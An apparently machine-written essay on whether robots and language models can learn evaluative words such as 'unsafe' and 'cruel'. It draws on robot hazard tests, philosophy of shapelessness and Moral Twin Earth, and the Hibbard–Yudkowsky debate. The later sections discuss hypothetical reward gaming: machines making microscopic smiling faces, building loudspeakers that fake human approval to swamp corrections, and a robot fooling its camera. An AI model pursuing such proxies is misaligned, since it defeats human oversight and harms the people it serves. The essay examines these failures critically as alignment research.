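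The other remedy left the VLA unchanged and used a separate VLM to stop it before it did any damage. The VLM flagged all the electrical, fire and privacy hazards and 93% of the threats to people, but also a third of the safe tasks in the fire category. It flagged none of the cases in which the robot would damage or throw away someone's belongings. Perhaps it applied "unsafe" in the everyday sense, in which throwing away a wallet is a mistake but not a danger, while the designers counted such losses as unsafe too.

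Chen and colleagues think that training on movements may suppress knowledge the original model had, or leave it unused. The judge's success suggests that a VLM can have this knowledge, but the judge was a different model, so the experiment can't show whether π0 had it before training on movements. It is also possible that π0 has the knowledge, for example that knives are dangerous to babies, but never learned to refuse a request. All its demonstrations showed a robot doing what it was told, and none connected danger with stopping. Either way, the tests support the third ability only where designers have added something to produce it, such as a filter, a judge or examples of refusal.

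Google's latest robots already divide the work this way. In Parada (2026), *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, one model reasons about the task and talks to people, while a VLA controls the body. The reasoning model can stop the robot if someone comes too close. A new test, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, recognizes whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain, but Parada gives no scores for it.

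## Whether examples can fix the meaning of an evaluative word

A robot could pass every safety test its designers wrote and still mean something different by "unsafe" than its owner does. The tests contain a finite number of cases, and the robot will eventually encounter one they don't include. Agreement on all the training cases suggests that the robot and its teacher share a meaning, but many different meanings can fit those cases and give different answers in new ones.

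An invented example shows how many. Suppose a robot describes each scene with three yes-or-no features: whether something is hot, whether something is sharp and whether a child is nearby. There are then $2^3 = 8$ kinds of scene. Each kind is either dangerous or not, which gives $2^8 = 256$ possible meanings for "dangerous". If the teacher labels six of the eight kinds, four meanings still fit everything the teacher has said. With $n$ features and $m$ different labelled cases, the number that fit is

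$$2^{\,2^n - m}$$

Ten yes-or-no features can describe 1,024 different cases. If 500 of them are labelled, the other 524 could each be labelled either way, so $2^{524}$ possible meanings, a number with 158 digits, fit the examples equally well. Which meaning a robot learns therefore depends on how it generalises, which computer scientists call its inductive bias. Logistic regression, for instance, can only separate positive cases from negative ones with a flat boundary.

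The same is true of "yellow", yet robots learn that word easily. Yellow things share a property that a camera can measure and a simple classifier will tend to find. Philosophers disagree about whether the things an evaluative word applies to share any comparable property.

### What cruel acts have in common

Most philosophers accept that two acts can't differ in value unless they also differ in some other way, a relation they call supervenience. If one act is cruel and another isn't, the acts must differ in what happened, whom they affected or what the agent intended. Supervenience doesn't imply that all cruel acts share some feature that we could describe without using evaluative words.

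In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), John McDowell argued that however many cruel acts we list, there may be no way to group exactly those acts together in non-evaluative terms. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, quotes McDowell's conclusion that seeing why they belong together "may essentially require understanding the supervening term", which in this case is "cruel". Someone without that understanding could memorise the whole list and still not know which other acts to call cruel. Simon Blackburn gave the idea its usual name, shapelessness.

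The philosopher Little's list of cruel acts includes kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party, but a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap isn't cruel. Kirchin, another philosopher, imagines an adult who won't share chocolate with a young child. This may be cruel, but it may be kind if the adult is worried about the child's teeth, and it may be kinder to share if someone has just hurt the child's feelings. Further details could keep reversing the verdict indefinitely. Roberts concludes that an outsider who ignored what people who use the word care about could not learn to imitate their use of it. A robot that learns "cruel" from a camera and a list of labels is in much the same position.

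Väyrynen distinguishes a weaker and a stronger version of the claim. The weaker version is that no non-evaluative description is part of the meaning of "cruel", so nobody could find one just by reflecting on the word. A robot could still learn the word, because a classifier gets its boundary from examples rather than from reflection. People likewise used "water" competently for thousands of years before anyone knew about H₂O. The stronger version is that no non-evaluative similarity unites cruel acts, however much anyone investigates. If that is true, a classifier that uses only non-evaluative features has no such similarity to learn.

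There is little evidence for the stronger version. Väyrynen could find no direct argument for it. McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice against the idea, and the boldest conclusion Väyrynen found in print was Kirchin's, that shapelessness may be true for all we know. Väyrynen also argues that the examples show nothing special about value, since "horse", "red" and "painful" are also notoriously hard to define in other terms. This is mildly encouraging for robots. Image classifiers recognise horses very well without a definition, so the lack of one doesn't by itself prevent learning.

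### The argument from finite learning

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, start from the way that descriptive information changes our moral judgements. We learn that someone broke a promise and think the act was wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life and decide that it was right, until we hear that many more people died as a result. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out their argument against shapelessness, which goes roughly as follows:

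1. People learn a word such as "right" from a limited number of cases.
2. They can then apply it correctly to cases they have never met.
3. The best explanation is that they have picked up something the cases have in common.

The common feature may be extremely complicated, and it may be a list of alternatives. Wittgenstein claimed that games have nothing in common except overlapping similarities. Suppose there are only four games. The first two share the feature $F_1$, the second and third share $F_2$, and the third and fourth share $F_3$. The four have no single feature in common, but each has $F_1$, $F_2$ or $F_3$, and a learner could pick up that pattern.

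Tsu gives several replies. One comes from Garfield, who argued that people could learn such a pattern only if it were short and clear, and that somebody should then have been able to state it by now. Neural networks have weakened this reply, since they regularly learn patterns that nobody can state. Another reply draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, whose subjects took longer to identify penguins as birds than to identify robins. They seem to have learned what typical birds are like, not a feature that all birds share. Horty's work on reasoning similarly suggests that people learn rules of thumb, such as "birds fly", and when to set them aside. A robot that learned "dangerous" in either way would identify knives and fires well, but would do worse with hazards that resemble neither.

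Tsu's last reply is McDowell's own view of what it takes to master a word. On this view, people can go on applying a word in the same way because they share interests, feelings and a sense of what matters. In Tsu's example, an elderly man puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer recognises this as filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common and still not understand why the term applies.

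Jackson, Pettit and Smith also think it would be incredible for people to apply a word so consistently to things that had nothing in common. Tsu answers that people consistently call two quite different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, "jade". Whether the two count as similar depends on how we measure similarity, and the argument doesn't include a measure.

McDowell claims only that there need not be a shape, so he could accept that there is one. Jackson, Pettit and Smith claim that there has to be one, and they are probably right in a weak sense. A brain is finite, and something about the brain and the case must determine what the person will call cruel. But the pattern may lie largely in people's reactions, and a robot that only compared the acts with one another could miss it. The argument also doesn't show that the pattern covers every possible case. People may have learned enough to agree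 about most of what happens in a kitchen but have no settled answer for a situation nobody has imagined.

### Hare's missionary and Moral Twin Earth

If people's reactions matter this much, two communities might use the same evaluative word for different things. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), R. M. Hare imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals with a grammar book that translates "good" into the islanders' language. The islanders' word is their most general term for commending people and things. But the missionary applies it to people who are meek and gentle, while the islanders apply it to those who are bold and collect a lot of scalps.

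Hare thought it obvious that the missionary and the islanders would be disagreeing about whom to admire. If the meaning of "good" were a set of qualities, they would only be talking about different things. As Merli explains in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002), Hare concluded that the evaluative meaning of "good" is primary, and that a purely descriptive account leaves out the endorsement.

A robot that learned "good" from the islanders' examples would accurately pick out people with many scalps. If the missionary called a gentle person good, the robot would think he was mistaken about how many scalps that person had. It would know which people the islanders call good, but not that they are recommending those people.

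The argument works less well for thick words. If a community applied "dangerous" to pillows and never to knives, and didn't expect pillows to hurt anybody, we would suspect a bad translation, even if people shouted the word urgently.

Some philosophers hold that a word can refer to something even when its users have no correct description of it. Before chemistry, "water" already referred to H₂O, because H₂O was what people were dealing with when they used the word. Richard Boyd extended this causal account to moral words, arguing that "good" refers to whatever natural property regulates people's use of it over time. If that is right, a robot with a crude classifier might still refer to danger when it uses "dangerous", much as people referred to gold before they could tell it from fool's gold.

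Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons raised the best-known objection in 1991. It adapts Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a distant planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Most philosophers agree that "water" refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, so an Earthling who says "that's water" and a twin who says "that isn't" about the same liquid may both be right.

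On Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" to praise, blame and decide what to do, just as we do. But suppose our use of the word tracks what produces the most happiness overall, while theirs tracks conformity to certain duties. An Earthling says it would be good to kill one innocent person to save many, and a twin says it would not. The causal account implies that the two speakers are talking about different properties, as with "water". Horgan and Timmons think the speakers plainly disagree.

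Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, add that the problem may also arise on Earth. Putnam and his colleague Robert Nozick disagreed about whether a government may tax people to pay for welfare. Both had thought about it for years, and more reflection seemed unlikely to lead them to agree. If different properties regulated their use of "wrong", the causal account would imply that they meant different things by the word and were not really disagreeing.

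In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* (2018), Väyrynen defends Boyd by pointing to a condition critics tend to overlook. On Boyd's account, a word refers to a property only if its users tend to form more accurate beliefs about that property over time. If further reasoning would bring the two planets' views together, the same property probably regulates both uses of the word, and the twins disagree, as Horgan and Timmons say. If their views would still differ even without bias or bad luck, at least one planet has no reliable way of finding out what is good. Väyrynen thinks it is then unclear whether both planets are talking about the same thing.

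In a related reply, Merli argues that people who had thought their moral theory through to the end would already have considered and rejected the twins' theory, so they might well deny that the twins mean the same by "right". Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, questions the method itself. English speakers are good judges of English, but nobody on Earth is competent in the twins' invented language, so our impressions of what their words mean are not evidence about what ours mean.

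In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons defend their intuitions against an attempt to debunk them. Elliott and Isserow argue in *Moral Kombat* (2024) that disagreement between communities creates no special problem for another kind of naturalism. Väyrynen's defence seems weakest where views never converge, because Putnam and Nozick appear to disagree even if they would never have come to agree.

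Boyd's condition is useful for thinking about robots even if his account of "good" is wrong. It implies that a word's meaning depends on how its use would change in response to more evidence and argument, as well as on the cases it has been applied to so far. If designers freeze a classifier after training it on pans and spoons, its use of "safe" can't change. A robot that would revise its use after learning about carbon monoxide has a better claim to mean by "safe" what its teacher means.

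### Learning happiness from smiles

The same issues arose in a dispute about how to give machines values. In *Super-intelligent machines* (2001), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that machines far more intelligent than people should have a built-in love for all humans. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build what these machines had learned into more complex machines as their basic values, so that they were rewarded for human happiness and punished for unhappiness.

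Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that a machine this intelligent would recognise human expressions better than people do and would certainly not be fooled by tiny pictures.

Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) distinguishes discrimination from classification. To discriminate between a person's smile and a picture of one, a machine only has to detect that the two images differ, which is trivial. To classify them, it also needs a boundary between what counts as a smile and what doesn't, and the images don't contain that boundary. Suppose the training set has three smiles as positive examples and frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. A classifier that accepts only people's smiles fits these examples, and so does one that also accepts microscopic smiling faces.

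Yudkowsky illustrates the point with a story that he says may not be true. Army researchers wanted a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. They had 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each. It classified all the remaining photographs correctly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise cloudy weather.

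In an email to Hibbard, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that a network the size of a galaxy would have done the same. In a second email, he pointed out that the researchers might have wanted a cloud detector and could have used exactly the same photographs, in which case a network that learned to detect tanks would have looked stupid. He concluded that more intelligence can't solve the problem, because the right answer depends on what the researchers wanted.

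In these emails, Hibbard objected that the army's network had failed because it lacked intelligence, and that he had never proposed using anything like it. He had also changed his design. In 2004 he had suggested two sets of learning processes that never stop. The first learns to recognise people and their happiness, and people's agreement reinforces it. The second learns how to behave, and the happiness that the first set recognises reinforces it. By June 2006 he had given up the idea of fixed recognition and listed several refinements. For example, the machine would count a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it would have no reason to kill unhappy people.

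Yudkowsky thought that continuous learning didn't solve the problem, because the machine could build tiny loudspeakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" and count them as agreement. Nobody could correct this mistake while the machine was too weak to build the loudspeakers, because the case would never come up. Once it could build them, it would build so many that people's protests would count for little in comparison.

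Hibbard's later design is an improvement because it lets people correct errors that the designers didn't foresee. But it works only while people can notice errors and their corrections still influence the machine. The simulated robot that held its gripper in front of the camera shows how easily people can miss an error. Yudkowsky is right that intelligence alone doesn't select the intended boundary, but a bad classification that fits the examples isn't necessarily one that a learner is likely to choose. The learner's choice depends on its inductive bias, and a machine that generalised much as people do would probably reject the loudspeakers.

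A perfect smile detector would still be a poor guide to happiness. Yudkowsky notes that a machine could classify every human expression as Hibbard would and then wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Smiles are a proxy for happiness, and the link between them holds only while nobody interferes with it.

### Why value-laden categories are hard to describe

Another argument is that drawing the boundary of a value-laden category can take more information than the examples contain. Suppose programmers teach a machine their idea of a person with examples of many living people and objects, but do not think to include a brain frozen after death in the hope of future revival. By most physical measures, the frozen brain is more like a rock than like any of the people in the examples, so a simple category that fits the examples would probably exclude it. But people who want the machine to protect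 every being that might have a mind would want it to treat the brain as a person until someone proves otherwise. Their reason comes from what they care about, which the machine could not learn by examining the brain.

One way to make this precise is to give simpler categories a higher prior probability:

$$P(C) \propto 2^{-L(C)}$$

Here $L(C)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of category $C$ in the terms the machine uses for facts about the world. Suppose, for illustration, that the simple category takes 100 bits to describe and the intended one takes 130. Both fit all the examples, so the machine favours the simple one by a factor of $2^{30}$, or about a billion to one. If the programmers added one frozen brain labelled "person", the simple category would no longer fit, but they would have to think of that case first.

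The same problem affects the word "important". If a cancer drug raises a patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, this may not matter much. If it raises the patient's serotonin by 5% and noticeably changes their mood, most people would call that an important side effect. A machine could predict both changes exactly and still be unable to identify which one to mention. Some researchers therefore prefer to start from a broader category that is easier to describe, such as all side effects, and have the machine minimise them or ask about them. A kitchen robot that did this would need no definition of "harmful", but it would ask many questions about trivial effects, such as dropping crumbs.

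The argument shows that a learner needs a lot of information about what people care about, but not that the learner can't get it. What people care about is a fact about the world, and people write about it constantly. The frozen brain is also a less clear case than it looks. Many people, even after careful thought, would deny that it is a person, so the programmers' own category may have no definite boundary for the machine to learn.

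*Magical Categories* makes a similar point with a real case. Terri Schiavo was an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to end her life support. A machine that had learned to tell living people from dead ones from pictures of ancient Greece could not work out whether ending her life support would be murder. No ancient Greek was on life support, so the considerations that divided her family would not have affected how anyone labelled the pictures.

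### Acting on several interpretations at once

If the examples leave several interpretations open, a machine could try to satisfy more than one of them. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed this as part of what he calls value extrapolation. His example is a machine that learns its goal from videos of happy people. The videos fit both the goal of making people happy and the goal of making more videos of happy people. Armstrong suggests keeping both goals and giving each diminishing returns, so that the more the machine has achieved on one goal, the less further progress on that goal counts.

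Suppose the machine has 100 units of effort. Each unit produces either one unit of human happiness, $h$, or ten units of happy video, $v$. If it maximises $h + v$, it will put all its effort into videos. If it maximises

$$\sqrt{h} + \sqrt{v}$$

it does best by spending about 9 units on people and 91 on videos. Most of its work is useless, but people do become happier.

Critics replied that a realistic machine would have to consider far more than two interpretations. If there were 999 rival interpretations, each as easy to satisfy as human happiness, human happiness would get only a thousandth of the machine's effort. One defender pointed out that "make people happy" also has many versions, and that satisfying any of them would do some good. The answer was that this helps only if the versions differ in ways that don't matter. When more of the differences matter, the number of wrong interpretations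 grows much faster than the number of acceptable ones.

Diminishing returns also don't prevent interpretations from conflicting. If a kitchen robot is unsure whether "safe" means that nobody gets burned or that the counter is clear, it can easily aim for both. But if one of its interpretations is that there should be no people in the kitchen, even a small effort toward this would be unwelcome.

Another commenter proposed that the machine treat a smile in its examples as evidence of the good state of mind that caused it, and value that state of mind. This is closer to what the teacher wants, and it would rule out the pictures and the loudspeakers. The machine would still need a good model of other minds, and a reason to prefer explanations involving minds over simpler ones about video files.

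### What language models change

In 2001 Hibbard expected machines to learn about happiness from expressions and voices. Today's models are also trained on what people write about happiness, including a great deal about why a forced smile doesn't count as happiness. The hazard tests show that these models apply "dangerous" well in text, so people's use of evaluative words contains patterns that a machine can learn.

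Language models support Jackson, Pettit and Smith up to a point, because a model is a finite system that learned from a finite number of cases and can usually apply an evaluative word to new ones. They aren't a good test of McDowell's view, though, because they didn't learn from neutral descriptions of acts. Their training text is full of evaluative words, along with the reasons, excuses and arguments that go with them. A model is therefore like an outsider who has spent years listening to insiders explain themselves. The pattern it has learned may still depend on human interests, as McDowell thought, since the text describes those interests at length.

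Language models also weaken the argument from complexity. A description that would be very long in terms of physics may be short when it uses concepts a model already has. The rule "Treat it as a person if it might still have a mind" is one sentence, and a model that has read about cryonics can apply it to the frozen brain. Such a model will also have read about Schiavo's case, which people argued about in print for years.

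Knowing how people use a word is different from being guided by it. An anthropologist on Hare's island, where people are called good for collecting scalps, could learn to predict whom the islanders will call good without wanting to collect scalps. A con artist may understand "trustworthy" better than most honest people do. By contrast, McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) describes a kind person as someone who is reliably aware of what a situation requires and acts because the situation requires it.

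LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that a machine needs language to share people's values robustly. The problem resembles that of a car owner who relies on a mechanic, where the two want different things and the mechanic knows more. LaCroix thinks that solving complex problems of this kind requires conveying a lot of information, and that nothing conveys it as well as language. Shared language may be necessary, but it clearly isn't sufficient, because a dishonest mechanic who speaks the owner's language and knows exactly what the owner would call a good repair can use this knowledge to make unnecessary work sound reasonable.

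Evaluative words can guide a robot's behaviour even if the robot lacks a kind person's motives. Designers can connect a model's judgements to the robot's behaviour, for instance by having the robot stop whenever the model outputs "unsafe". However, this connection is separate from the model's ability to apply the words correctly, and it can also make the robot do what the model classes as bad. When Sermanet and colleagues told a model to swap good and bad, it could presumably follow the instruction only because it could already distinguish the two.

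Using a word to choose actions also changes the cases it has to cover. When a model describes ordinary kitchens, most scenes resemble something in its training text, and it can interpolate between familiar examples. A robot that searches for the action with the highest safety score may settle on something that nobody would ordinarily do or write about, because the model overrates it. The smiling faces and the loudspeakers are extreme cases of this. A robot that used the word "safe" only to reject bad plans would have this problem less often than one that tried to make its kitchen as safe as possible.

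The teacher could answer some new cases at once, and a learner that gets those wrong has misunderstood the word. In other cases the teacher has no answer yet. When ventilators first kept patients breathing after their brains had stopped working, doctors and families had to argue about whether those patients were alive. Nobody's earlier use of "alive" settled the question, so no set of examples could have taught a machine the answer in advance. The machine could still have learned which considerations mattered to people, raised them in the argument, and waited for people to decide before switching off a ventilator.
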